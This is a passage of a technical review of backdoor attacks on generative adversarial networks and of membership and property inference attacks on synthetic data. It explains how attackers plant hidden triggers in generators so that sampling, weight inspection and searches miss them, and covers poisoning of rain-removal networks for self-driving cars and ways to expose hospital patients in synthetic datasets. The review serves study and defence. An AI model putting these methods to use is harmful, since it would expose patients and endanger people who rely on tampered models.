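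| CIFAR-10 | BAAAN | 1.023 | 54.311 | 337.3 | 0.2179 |
| CIFAR-10 | TrAIL | 2.261 | 53.561 | 857.1 | 0.5112 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReD | 0.0029 | 51.524 | 1069.1 | 0.0024 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReX | 0.0030 | 51.625 | 1078.2 | 362.50 |

All four attacks reproduced the devil's face closely with little or no increase in FID. ReD and ReX even scored slightly better than the clean generator on MNIST, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. ReX changed ordinary output least. On CIFAR-10, its images differed from the clean generator's by an average squared distance of 0.0028, compared with 1.313 for ReD.

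None of a million samples looked like the target. With ReD and ReX, the closest sample was about as far from the target as the closest sample from a clean generator. TrAIL on both datasets and BAAAN on CIFAR-10 produced samples noticeably closer to the target, but a defender would need to know the target and have a clean generator for comparison to detect this.

The search found the target in every generator except those altered by ReX. On MNIST it got within 0.0021 for ReD, but only within 815.51 for ReX, hardly better than the 820.64 it reached on a clean generator. Rawat and colleagues suspected that separating the old and new signals left the search with almost no gradient to follow. The search figures are the worst results among five triggers, because an attacker is assumed to choose the one that is hardest to find. The search may therefore have succeeded against ReX for some of the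 other triggers. It did succeed on a variational autoencoder altered with ReX, where it got within 0.0238, though that network's small size (195,000 parameters) may have made the search easier.

TrAIL was the most sensitive to the attacker's choice of trigger. When the trigger was a code of all zeros, TrAIL's FID on MNIST rose to 277.5, while the FIDs for ReD and ReX stayed near 7. ReD and ReX also worked when every number in the trigger was 100, far outside the range of ordinary sampling.

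In the harder test, the infinite set of triggers had to produce a whole distribution of hidden outputs. A digit generator had to produce pictures of clothing whenever the first 50 numbers of its input were zero. The FID between the hidden output and real clothing pictures was 0.974 with ReD and 3.665 with ReX, compared with 0.412 for the separate clothing generator that both methods copied. ReX again changed the ordinary digits much less, by 0.855 compared with 17.331 for ReD.

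### Larger generators

Rawat and colleagues attacked StyleGAN through a feature of its design. One part of the generator turns the latent code into a second vector of 512 numbers. The other part, which draws the picture, receives 18 copies of that vector at different points. If the 18 vectors are allowed to differ, the drawing part can produce images that are nothing like faces. Rawat and colleagues searched for 18 vectors that would make it draw a stop sign, and got a recognisable one with some visible flaws.

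They then replaced the copying step with a trainable layer. Given the trigger, the layer returns the 18 vectors for the stop sign, and given any other code, it returns 18 nearly identical copies as before. Its 512 × 18 × 512 weights, about 4.7 million, make the model 18% larger. The attack took less than a day on one GPU, compared with 41 days for the original training. Over 10,000 ordinary samples, pixel values changed by just over 2% on average.

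This version of ReX has no telltale blocks of zeros, and Rawat and colleagues thought that only an optimisation search could detect it. But the original StyleGAN has no trainable weights at the copying step, so a defender who compares the downloaded model with the published design would see the extra layer. A search would have to vary the 512-number latent code, because varying the 18 vectors instead would produce a stop sign even in a clean StyleGAN.

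They also attacked WaveGAN, which produces sound, using a version trained on one-second extracts of Bach piano music. The aim was for ten triggers to produce a drum sound. A filter at the end of the network made training difficult, so they worked out what the signal should be before the filter and trained towards that. ReD and ReX reproduced the drum about equally well, with distances of 0.430 and 0.421. But ReD changed the ordinary piano output far more, with a squared distance of 3,028.9, against 1.4 for ReX.

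### Why the target leaks and sampling still misses it

A neural network without a switch is continuous, so a small enough change to the latent code changes the output only slightly. Codes very close to the trigger must therefore produce images very close to the target. This is the idea behind Proposition 2, which states that if the trigger lies where ordinary sampling can reach, and the target differs from all ordinary images by at least some distance $\varepsilon$, a random code has a nonzero chance of producing an image outside the ordinary set.

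That chance can be very small. Suppose the output moves by at most $L$ units when the code moves by one unit. Every code within $\varepsilon/L$ of the trigger then gives an image less than $\varepsilon$ from the target, which is too close to be an ordinary image. These codes fill a ball whose volume is proportional to $(\varepsilon/L)^d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the code. With $d = 100$, an attacker who doubles $L$ divides the ball's volume by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

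Rawat and colleagues gave an example in which the leak covers a far larger region. The generator misbehaves whenever all 128 numbers in its latent code are positive. Each number is positive half the time, so the chance that a random code triggers the misbehaviour is $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. A defender who drew a billion samples every second would wait about $10^{22}$ years, on average, to see it happen.

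If a million test samples would almost certainly miss the target, a million images made in normal use would almost certainly miss it too. The trigger itself therefore poses little risk to an operator who draws latent codes from the standard distribution with a seed that no outsider can predict. Rejecting codes with extreme values would also block BAAAN's trigger value of −100. Both precautions fail if the attacker is an insider who can bypass them.

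An attacker can try to get around Proposition 2 by placing the trigger far from ordinary codes, although this may require unusually large weights in the first layers. The attacker can also tell users to draw codes from an unusual distribution with gaps, and put the trigger in a gap. Rawat and colleagues advised treating any non-standard distribution as a warning sign. Proposition 2 does not apply to the computation bypass, because its switch makes the output jump.

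### What a defender can detect

Because of the bypass, no test that relies only on outputs can show that a generator has no backdoor. A customer who sends codes to a web service and receives images could sample indefinitely without finding the second path, and sampling is the only one of the four checks that works with black-box access.

Inspecting the weights, which requires white-box access, exposes the bypass and, in the small generators, the blocks of zeros that ReX leaves. It does not expose TrAIL or ReD, which keep a standard structure. An attacker might disguise ReX by replacing the zeros with tiny random numbers, though Rawat and colleagues did not test this. They suggested checking whether a model is larger than its task requires, but published designs for similar tasks differ tenfold in size, so they found it hard to say what counts as too large.

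White-box access also lets a defender watch the network's activity. Units that stay inactive for thousands of ordinary codes may respond only to a trigger, and erratic gradients may mean that the attacker has tried to obstruct a search. Rawat and colleagues recommended both checks but reported no detection rates for them.

The optimisation search needs the weights too, because it follows gradients back through the network. As tested, it also needs a copy of the hidden image, because it minimises the distance to that exact image. A real defender would not know to look for a devil's face. Rawat and colleagues suggested searching instead for outputs far from typical ones, but the results above do not measure how well that works. A generator without a backdoor can also produce strange images, so such a search could raise false alarms.

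They did find that searching for codes that strongly activate the added weights worked better against ReX, but they considered this search unrealistic because the defender must know which weights were added. In the small generators, however, a defender could identify those weights from the blocks of zeros and then search. This would not work on the altered StyleGAN, whose new layer has no such blocks.

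Researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can carry backdoors that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can instead try to remove any hidden backdoor, for example by training a new generator to reproduce the suspect one's outputs on ordinary codes only. This training never includes the trigger, so it gives the new generator no examples of the hidden response. In a test on MNIST by Rawat and colleagues, the new generator's output for the trigger was far from the target, at a distance of 979.8 for TrAIL, 1,417.7 for BAAAN, and about 2,300 for ReD and ReX.

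The treatment altered ordinary images more than the attack had. The new generator's ordinary images were an average squared distance of 12 to 24 from the suspect generator's, whereas ReD had moved them by only 0.11. Someone who downloads a model may also lack the computing power and skill to train a new generator, and nobody has shown that the treatment works on a model as large as StyleGAN.

Pruning takes less work. The defender runs 10,000 ordinary codes through the generator and removes the units that respond least. This partly worked on MNIST, despite Mohus and Li's doubts. Removing half the units in the first layer changed ordinary digits little but broke up the devil's face in the TrAIL, ReD and ReX generators. The trigger produced a normal digit only in the ReX generator. BAAAN's target remained almost unchanged.

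These tests of removal looked only at the original trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied several defences to classifiers until the original trigger worked no better than chance. They then searched for other patterns and found some that set off the same behaviour more than 90% of the time. A generator may not behave the same way, but a defender could check by repeating the search for the target after the treatment.

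### When the input is a picture

An attacker can activate a backdoor in an image-to-image GAN much more easily, because the trigger can be part of the scene. In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues attacked networks that clean up camera images for self-driving cars, including a rain remover trained with a discriminator. The rain remover learns from pairs of pictures, one with raindrops and one without. The attacker pastes a red traffic light into the rainy picture and a green one at the same place in the clear picture, so the network learns to turn the light green while it removes the rain.

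To hide the behaviour, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a particular street sign. Half of the altered pairs include the sign and change the light's colour, while the other half omit the sign and leave the light unchanged. The model then behaves like a normal rain remover in tests without the sign. This attack can work through the training data alone, whereas BAAAN, TrAIL, ReD and ReX require control of training. Ding and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning (further training on the victim's own data) did not fully remove the behaviour, which matters to companies that adapt a public model instead of building one.

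*I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that remove noise from pictures or enlarge them. The attacker first computes a single faint pattern that, when added to any picture, pushes the network's output towards a chosen image. The attacker then uses this pattern as the trigger and retrains the network on the sum of a normal loss and a backdoor loss, much as in ReD. In another version, the output looks like a properly cleaned picture but contains a faint pattern that makes a separate, untampered classifier misclassify it.

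Jiang and colleagues presented these networks as different from GANs because they have no generator or discriminator. The difference matters less after training, when the discriminator is no longer used and an image-to-image generator also turns one picture into another. Their retraining method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it could probably be adapted to such a generator.

Few later attacks or defences concern GANs specifically. Jiang and colleagues' review of earlier work lists three papers on GAN backdoors, including Jin and Li's hospital attack, which uses no trigger after training. Faisal and Jhuma added another attack in 2025, but the evidence for it is weak, as described earlier. Rawat and colleagues still provide the best measurements of defences for generators with triggered latent codes, mostly on images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller. Newer research concentrates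 on diffusion models, as *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) and *BackdoorDM* (2025) illustrate.

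## Can an outsider tell whose data trained a GAN?

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a particular record helped to train a GAN, mostly when the training set was small, the record is unusual or the discriminator is public. Unlike a backdoor attacker, they don't have to change the GAN's data or weights, and sometimes they need only a file of synthetic records that a hospital has published. When a GAN was trained on many thousands of records and the attacker sees only its output, the published attacks usually do little better than guessing on average, though a few people can still be badly exposed.

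### The membership game

Researchers study membership inference as a game. In the version used in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025), a challenger draws a training set from a population, trains a generator on it and produces synthetic data. The challenger then flips a coin to pick either a record from the training set (a member) or a fresh record from the same population (a non-member). The attacker sees that record, plus whatever else the threat model allows, and guesses whether it is a member.

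The attacker needs a trace of the particular record, because members and non-members come from the same population and knowing what patients generally look like doesn't help tell them apart. Nearly all attacks compute a score $f(x)$ for the record $x$ and guess "member" when the score exceeds a threshold.

*Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of the harm. A hospital publishes synthetic data based on its cancer patients, and an insurer tests whether a new applicant was among them. Everyone in the training set had cancer, so membership reveals the diagnosis. To run the test, the insurer must already have much of the applicant's record, but it doesn't need to know the diagnosis. The same attack can also help people whose data was used without permission. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (Chow, Samiullah and colleagues,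 2025) points out that a musician could use it as evidence that a company trained a model on their work.

An attack with an AUC near 0.5 can still seriously harm a few people. Suppose an attack ranks 20 of 1,000 members above every non-member and scores everyone else at random. Its AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, close to that of random guessing, but it has exposed 20 people. Generators do memorise unevenly. Ward, Wang and Cheng cite earlier work in which one generator overfitted to the minority class in a medical dataset and another copied many records from certain demographic groups.

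Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate (the share of members that the attack catches) at a low false positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly flags). If an insurer screens 10,000 applicants, 100 of whom are in the training set, an attack that catches 21% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members will flag 21 members and 990 non-members. An attack that catches 5% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members will flag 5 members and about 10 non-members. A person flagged by the second attack has about a one in three chance of being in the training set, compared with about one in fifty for the first.

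### Reading the discriminator

In *LOGAN* (2019), the first membership attack on generative models, Hayes, Melis and colleagues exploited the discriminator's tendency to score training records higher than other genuine ones. Their white-box attacker runs every candidate record through the discriminator, sorts the records by score and labels the top $n$ as members, where $n$ is the size of the training set. The attack needs no further training. Chow and colleagues put its success rate at 95% in the original work, which used images.

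Chow and colleagues got a very different result with MuseGAN, which writes music for five instruments as a grid of notes. They trained one model on 12,992 samples, about half their collection. On average, 50.4% of the samples that the attack labelled as members of the training set were members, compared with the 49.7% expected from random labels.

Chow and colleagues then tried to provoke overfitting by training a second model on 2,639 samples for ten times as many rounds. The success rate fell to 11%, which they described as even worse performance, but guessing would also give about 11% because only 10.1% of the samples in this test were members. The best of the ten saved versions of the model reached 13.4%, a weak signal at most. The researchers had limited computing power, and they suggested that their models may not have overfitted much or that music is too repetitive for single pieces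 to leave a clear trace.

An owner can block this attack by keeping the discriminator private, so most later attacks use only the generator's output.

### Looking for nearby samples

If a GAN has memorised a record, some of its output should lie unusually close to that record. In *GAN-Leaks* (2020), Chen, Yu and colleagues scored a record by its distance to the nearest generated sample:

$$f(x) = -\min_{g \in S} d(x, g)$$

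Here $S$ is the set of generated samples and $d$ is a distance measure. The minus sign gives closer matches higher scores. An attacker who can choose the latent code can search for the one whose output is closest to the record, instead of relying on random samples.

An attack that uses only a record's distance to the nearest generated sample tends to flag typical records as training data, because a generator produces many ordinary samples whether or not it has seen a given ordinary person. Chen and colleagues corrected for this with a reference generator trained on other data from the same population. They took a record's distance to the target generator's nearest sample and subtracted its distance to the reference generator's nearest sample. If an ordinary patient's record lies 0.2 from the nearest sample of each generator, the difference is zero, so the close match is not evidence of membership.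 If an unusual patient's record lies 1.0 from the target's nearest sample and 1.8 from the reference's, the difference is −0.8, which suggests membership even though the match is much less close.

The Monte Carlo attack by Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019) counts samples instead of relying on the nearest one:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[d(x, g_i) \le r]$$

The attacker scores a record by the share of $N$ generated samples within a radius $r$ of it. The attacker sets $r$ to the median distance between each candidate record and its nearest generated sample. According to Chow and colleagues, accuracy for single records was often around 50–60% on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 50%.

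Hilprecht and colleagues also tested an attack on whole sets, in which the attacker has two groups of records, one all members and the other all non-members, and guesses which is which. Adding up many weak signals cancels some of the noise, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 80%. This version suits a music label that wants to know whether a company trained on its catalogue, since the label doesn't need an answer for each song.

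On the smaller music model, the single-record attack was right 48–51% of the time. The set attack scored 100% in every test, but each test was a single comparison, so it could only score 0% or 100%. Chow and colleagues suspected a problem with their distance measure, which compared the grids of notes cell by cell. If a generator copied a melody but started it one step later, most notes would no longer line up, and the copy would measure as no closer to the original than an unrelated piece.

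### Comparing the output with a reference population

DOMIAS (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023) detects overfitting by comparing densities. The attacker has the synthetic data and a reference set of genuine records from the same population, and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{p_S(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

where $p_S$ and $p_R$ are the estimated densities of the synthetic and reference data. Suppose each set has 1,000 records. Near an ordinary patient there are 30 synthetic records and 30 reference records, so the ratio is 1. Near an unusual patient there are 4 synthetic records and 1 reference record, so the ratio is 4. The Monte Carlo attack would rank the ordinary patient higher, with 30 neighbours against 4. DOMIAS ranks the unusual patient higher, because the generator produces such patients four times as often as the population does.

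Counts as small as 4 and 1 can easily arise by chance, so the attacker needs a large reference set. One of the original DOMIAS experiments used 500 training records and 10,000 reference records. The reference set must also match the population. If the hospital's patients are older than those in the reference set, every older patient gets a high ratio, whether or not their record was in the training data.

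In the black-box form of LOGAN, the attacker trains a classifier to tell synthetic records from reference records and uses its output as the score. With equal numbers of each, the ideal output is $p_S(x)/(p_S(x)+p_R(x))$, as it is for a GAN's own discriminator. This score increases with the same ratio that DOMIAS uses, so it ranks the two patients in the same order, with 0.8 for the unusual patient and 0.5 for the ordinary one.

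Ward, Wang and Cheng argued that DOMIAS tests the wrong thing. A high ratio shows that the generator favours a region, but it doesn't show that this record is the cause. Their attack, Gen-LRA, fits a density estimate to the reference set, adds the candidate record, and fits it again. If the record was a member, adding it should make the nearby synthetic records look more probable. For the $k$ synthetic records nearest to $x$, the score is approximately

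$$f(x) \approx \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{s \in S_k(x)}\left[\frac{K_h(s-x)}{p_R(s)} - 1\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of reference records and $K_h$ is a bell-shaped curve of width $h$ centred on the candidate. A term is large when a synthetic record lies close to the candidate where genuine records are rare. DOMIAS computes one ratio at the candidate, whereas Gen-LRA adds up evidence from several synthetic neighbours (ten by default).

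A simulation showed when the extra neighbours help. Half of the synthetic records were noisy copies of training records, and half were fresh draws from the population. When the copies were nearly exact, DOMIAS, the nearest-sample attack and Gen-LRA all reached an AUC of about 0.69. With more noise, the AUC of the first two fell sharply and Gen-LRA's fell less, because a training record no longer had one close copy but still had several loose ones nearby. With heavy noise, every attack failed. The simulated data followed the same model of overfitting that Gen-LRA's theory assumes, so real generators are a harder test.

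Ward, Wang and Cheng ran Gen-LRA and eight other attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets from nine kinds of generator. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC in 38.6% of cases. Over the 100 cases with the most leakage, its AUC averaged 0.589, and it identified 5.1% of training records at a false positive rate of zero. But 42 of the top 100 cases by AUC came from RealTabFormer, a generator built like a language model that often produces near-exact copies of its training records, so the figures for the worst cases are weak evidence about GANs.

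### Shadow models and unusual records

A shadow-model attack tests one person at a time and requires far more work. The attacker knows the target generator's type and has a large supply of similar records. The attacker builds many training sets from these records, adds the person's record to half of them, and trains a generator on each set. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish synthetic data from generators trained with the person's record from that of generators trained without it, and applies the classifier to the published synthetic data.

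In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) trained 1,200 generators for each such attack and needed reference data 10 to 50 times the size of the training set. They proposed a less demanding test, in which a developer trains two generators, each on a different set of records, and trains a classifier to tell their synthetic data apart. The developer then checks whether the classifier can also sort the real records into the correct training sets. If it can, the synthetic data must carry traces of particular records. ReMIA measures leakage but is not a realistic attack, since no outsider would have two such synthetic datasets and a list of records known to belong to one training set or the other.

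The table shows AUCs for generators trained on 1,000 records from Adult, a census dataset that researchers often use for such tests. The "unusual" record is the one furthest from its neighbours, and the "typical" one is at the median distance.

| Generator | DOMIAS | ReMIA | Shadow models, typical record | Shadow models, unusual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN (a GAN) | 0.510 | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.592 |
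| ARF (random forests) | 0.533 | 0.592 | 0.512 | 0.626 |
| SynthPop (predicts one column after another) | 0.595 | 0.674 | 0.669 | 0.790 |
| BayNet (a Bayesian network) | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.828 |

CTGAN leaked less than the other three on almost every measure. An auditor who ran only DOMIAS would have concluded that CTGAN leaked almost nothing, but shadow models had a 59% chance of ranking a dataset made with the unusual person's record above one made without it. ReMIA does not solve this problem, because across datasets and generators its scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the shadow-model results for typical records but only 0.17 for unusual ones.

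Scassola and colleagues work for Aindo, which develops synthetic-data software, and they included its generator in the tests. It did no better than CTGAN, with an AUC of 0.633 for the unusual record, so the comparison doesn't seem to favour their product.

Ward, Wang and Cheng object that shadow models measure a risk that the owner can avoid by not saying which generator produced the data. This protection works only while the generator stays secret. Some developers publish their methods, and an attacker can try the few popular generators in turn, although the attack already takes a lot of computing and would have to be repeated for each one.

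### How much do GANs for tables leak?

An attacker who doesn't know the generator also doesn't know which attack will work best. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, compared eight attacks on 2,565 combinations of generator, dataset and random seed. The Data Plagiarism Index, which counts the synthetic and reference records among the nearest neighbours of a person's record, had the highest AUC most often, but in only 16.2% of cases. Gen-LRA, the clear leader in the tests by Ward, Wang and Cheng, had the fifth-best average rank in this comparison. With one generator, pairs of attacks often disagreed on 20–40% of the records.

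Combining attacks gave steadier results. In 90.6% of the synthetic datasets, a randomly chosen combination had a higher AUC than a randomly chosen single attack. The combination with the best average rank (3.68) weighted each attack by how often it had won in the same benchmark, which gave it an unfair advantage. The advantage was probably small, since a simple majority vote had an average rank of 3.71. A combination seldom beats the best attack for a given dataset, but it protects the attacker from choosing a bad one.

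*Synth-MIA* takes the developer's side of this problem. The developer runs every available attack and reports the highest score. Across 48 datasets, the results for four of the nine generators were as follows:

| Generator | Average of the best AUCs | Members caught with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN (a GAN) | 0.544 | 2.8% |
| AdsGAN (a GAN) | 0.546 | 2.9% |
| PATE-GAN (a GAN trained with differential privacy, ε = 1) | 0.536 | 2.7% |
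| RealTabFormer | 0.594 | 5.3% |

Ward, Wang and colleagues concluded that every type of generator made 2–5% of its training set perfectly detectable. This is probably too strong for the GANs, because the best of many attacks tends to score above chance even when all of them are useless, especially on small datasets. A table with 1,000 rows gave 800 members and 100 non-members for the test. If an attack's scores were random, each member would have a 1 in 101 chance of outscoring all 100 non-members, so the attack would identify about 1% of members with no false positives. The best of ten independent random attacks would identify about 3% on average, and the best AUC would average about 0.55. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, those figures would be about 0.3% and 0.52.

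Much of the apparent leakage from CTGAN and AdsGAN could therefore be luck. PATE-GAN's results support this reading, because it scores almost the same even though its training strictly limits the influence of any one record. RealTabFormer's higher scores are harder to explain by luck. To separate leakage from luck, a developer could choose the attack that performs best on one part of the test records and measure its performance on another.

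Many developers use a simpler check. They measure how far each training record is from the nearest synthetic record and from the nearest record in a real held-out set, and flag a risk if the synthetic record is closer more than half the time. Poor synthetic data can hide a leak from this check. CTGAN passes easily on Adult, with a score of only 12.5%, because its records are less realistic than real ones and so tend to lie further from the training data. In tests by Scassola and colleagues, the check found a risk in 3 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator, while ReMIA found a risk in 24 of the 33. In the *Synth-MIA* tests, a similar distance measure correlated only weakly (0.225) with the best attack's AUC.

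### Does a larger training set protect people?

Leakage usually falls as the training set grows. Suppose a generator places a tenth of its output close to training records. With 100 records, 0.1% of the output falls near each one, and with 10,000 records, only 0.001% does. The density of ordinary output around each record stays the same, so the extra samples become harder to notice. A generator of fixed size also has less capacity to memorise each record.

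Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, tested this on intensive care records. Each record contained nine time series, such as heart rate and blood pressure, with 288 time points. The researchers trained four kinds of generator, including a GAN called GHOSTS and a diffusion model, on training sets of different sizes, up to about 21,000 hospital stays. The attackers saw only synthetic data and, in some cases, genuine reference records. When the training set had more than 500 stays, no attack did better than chance against any of the generators. With smaller training sets, several attacks worked, especially against the diffusion model.

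Their title also calls such models "privacy preserving", which is more than the experiment can show. To check the attacks, they replaced the synthetic data with the actual training data, the worst leak possible. The classifier form of LOGAN and one version of DOMIAS still failed on the time series when there were more than 250 records. The calibrated form of GAN-Leaks did no better than chance at 16,000 records. An attack that cannot recognise the training data will also miss a generator that copies it, so its failure on larger training sets is no evidence of privacy. The other attacks passed this check at more sizes, so their failures are stronger evidence.

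Zhumagambetov and colleagues also measured attack success by AUC and at a threshold that labels half of all records as members. Neither measure would reveal a handful of exposed patients, such as the 20 in the earlier example. They excluded attacks on the discriminator as unrealistic and did not test shadow models, the method that found the most leakage from CTGAN. The study gives good evidence that a hospital with thousands of patients faces little risk, on average, from an attacker who uses the simpler methods. But the same results point to a real risk for a rare-disease registry, which may have fewer than 500 patients.

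Records from other American hospitals worked about as well for reference data as records held back from the original source, so an attacker needs no inside access to the hospital that published the data.

Other benchmarks give weaker support for the link between small training sets and leakage. In the *Synth-MIA* tests, the correlation between training-set size and the best AUC was −0.24. Part of that correlation may have nothing to do with leakage, because smaller datasets also had fewer test records, which makes the highest of several scores larger by chance. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, found that doubling the training data instead raised the true positive rate of a membership attack by 0.5. However, they describe black-box signals for a diffusion model and two language-style models, not for the one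 GAN in their study, so this result may not apply to GANs.

### Facts about the whole dataset

A large training set does not protect against property inference, in which an attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of women or of patients with a certain condition. A company may regard such facts as trade secrets, and an outside auditor may want them to check a model for bias.

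Zhou, Chen and colleagues presented the first such attacks on GANs in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2022). With black-box access, the attacker generates many samples, labels them with a classifier and uses the share with the property to estimate the share in the training data. With 10,000 samples, random variation in the estimate is only about half a percentage point. The estimate is more accurate when the generator fits its data well, so better training increases this kind of leakage.

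The estimate can still be far off if the generator distorts the proportions. For example, an attacker who sampled the worst face GAN that Mohus and colleagues trained would have estimated the share of people with high cheekbones at 6% instead of 45%.

Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger attack for someone who can choose the latent codes. The attacker trains shadow GANs on datasets with known shares of the property, searches for a set of latent codes whose outputs best reveal the share, and then feeds the same codes to the target. Because the attacker has seen how GANs distort the proportions, they can correct some of the error. Zhou and colleagues reported strong results for four types of GAN on five tasks, and showed that knowing the share can improve membership inference.

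### Recognising a person instead of a photograph

In the membership game, the attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training set. With faces, people are more likely to care whether the developer used any photograph of them, and an attacker may not have the exact one. *This Person (Probably) Exists* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) studies this case with an attack that uses a face-recognition network, which turns each photograph into a list of numbers so that two pictures of the same person get similar lists. If a generated face is unusually similar to a new photograph of someone, the attacker guesses that the training set included that person.

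Webster and colleagues' attack could identify people in the training set from photographs that the GAN had never seen. An attack that compares pixels would miss these matches, because a different pose or background changes most of the picture. They also found that a person with an unusually large number of photographs could be at risk even when the dataset was diverse. Adding more people to the dataset may therefore do little to protect someone who already appears in it many times.

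The same problem can arise with hospital data. The roughly 21,000 stays in the intensive-care study came from 16,320 patients, some of whom had more than one stay. Zhumagambetov and colleagues scored each stay separately, so their results don't show whether an attacker could identify those patients more reliably by combining the scores for all their stays.

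## How well do privacy defences protect the training data?

Most defences for a GAN's training data make known attacks less accurate, but they come without a proof of privacy, so nobody knows how well they would work against a better attack. Differential privacy has such a proof, but it greatly lowers the quality of the generated data, and the proof doesn't apply if the code departs from the method it covers.

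### Making the GAN memorise less

LOGAN exploits the gap between a discriminator's scores for training records and its scores for other real records. This gap usually grows during training, so a developer can limit it by stopping early. To decide when to stop, the developer keeps some real records out of training and checks when their average score starts to fall below the training set's average. Regularisation also narrows the gap by restricting the networks, for example by switching off random units during training (dropout) or penalising large weights.

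These measures need little extra computation, but they reduce the average gap between training and held-out records, which can be small even when some records are exposed. Suppose a discriminator gives 20 of 1,000 training records a score of 0.9 and every other record 0.5. The training set then averages 0.508 and the held-out records 0.5. A developer could dismiss that difference as noise, although an attacker could pick out all 20 people. Hayes and colleagues, who introduced LOGAN, reported that the defences they tried either did not work or made training less stable or the samples worse.

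A method called privGAN builds an attacker into the training. The developer splits the data into several parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each. An extra network learns to identify which generator made each synthetic item, and the generators learn to fool both this network and their own discriminators. A generator that memorised a record would be easier to identify, because the others never had that record, so the training would discourage memorisation. But this protects only against differences that the extra network detects. A rare value that appears in one synthetic item out of thousands hardly affects that network's training, and an attacker interested in one person may look for exactly that value.

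### Releasing data that passes a similarity check

Instead of changing the training, a developer can test the synthetic data before releasing it, often with a distance check like the one described earlier. In a common version, known as distance to closest record (DCR), the developer compares how far synthetic records and held-out real records are from their nearest training records. The data pass if

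$$d_{5\%}(\text{synthetic}, \text{training}) \ge d_{5\%}(\text{held-out}, \text{training})$$

where $d_{5\%}$ is the distance that only the closest 5% of records fall below. If this distance is 0.12 for the synthetic records and 0.10 for the held-out ones, the synthetic data are no closer to the training set than new real data would be, and the developer declares them private. Some developers also count exact matches. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that a match does not prove memorisation, because two people can have the same values, and that a lack of matches does not prove privacy. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that people who use similarity alone as a privacy measure rarely explain their reasoning.

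Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) compared these checks with real attacks in *The DCR Delusion*. They used CTGAN and two simpler generators on three datasets and produced more than 10,000 synthetic tables. For each of the nine combinations of generator and dataset, they chose 100 unusual people and ran a shadow-model attack on each, using 1,000 generators to train the attack and another 1,000 to test it.

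In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic table passed a strict version of the check that also counted exact matches. Yet in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a sizeable share of the 100 people, and for some it exceeded 0.8. Luck cannot explain these results, because with 500 test tables made with a person's record and 500 made without it, the AUC of an attack that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.018, which puts 0.6 more than five standard errors above chance.

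The check did not remove the tables most vulnerable to the attack. With one generator, 12% of the tables based on British census data failed the check, but the attack worked just as well on the tables that passed as on the whole set.

The most exposed person, in a CTGAN test on the census dataset Adult, was the only one in the dataset whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables when the person's record was in the training set, and in none when it was not. An attacker who only looked for the value would have an AUC of 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96, so this clue alone accounts for the measured 0.94. The distance check missed this leak because country is only one of 15 columns. The synthetic records that contained the value differed from the real person in other columns, and were not even the closest records to that person.

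An attacker could use this clue without shadow models, just by knowing that nobody else who might be in the training set came from the Netherlands. A developer could check for unique values, but Yao and colleagues argue that leaks can also come from combinations of values that no fixed check anticipates.

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso had already found, in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), that unusual people are especially vulnerable, but others are at risk too. When Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 people in one BayNet training set, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54 of them. Every table in that test passed the checks too.

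### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single record. A random training procedure $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The result $M(D)$ might be a finished generator. If δ is 0 and ε is 1, no result can be more than $e$ (about 2.72) times as likely with a person's record as without it.

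δ allows for a small chance that the privacy guarantee fails. A program that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε at zero. With 60,000 records and δ at $10^{-5}$, it would expose 0.6 records on average, so δ should be well below one divided by the number of records.

The definition holds for every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. To see what it allows, let $S$ be all the results that lead an attacker to say "member". The share of members that the attacker catches is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the share of non-members wrongly flagged. Applying the same rule to the results that lead to "non-member" gives a second limit, and together they cap the AUC at $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. With δ left out, the limits are:

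| | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio between the two probabilities | 2.72 | 22,026 |
| Members caught when 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged | At most 2.7% | At most 99.996% |
| An insurer's certainty about an applicant, starting from 1% | At most 2.7% | At most 99.6% |
| Highest possible AUC | 0.73 | 0.99995 |

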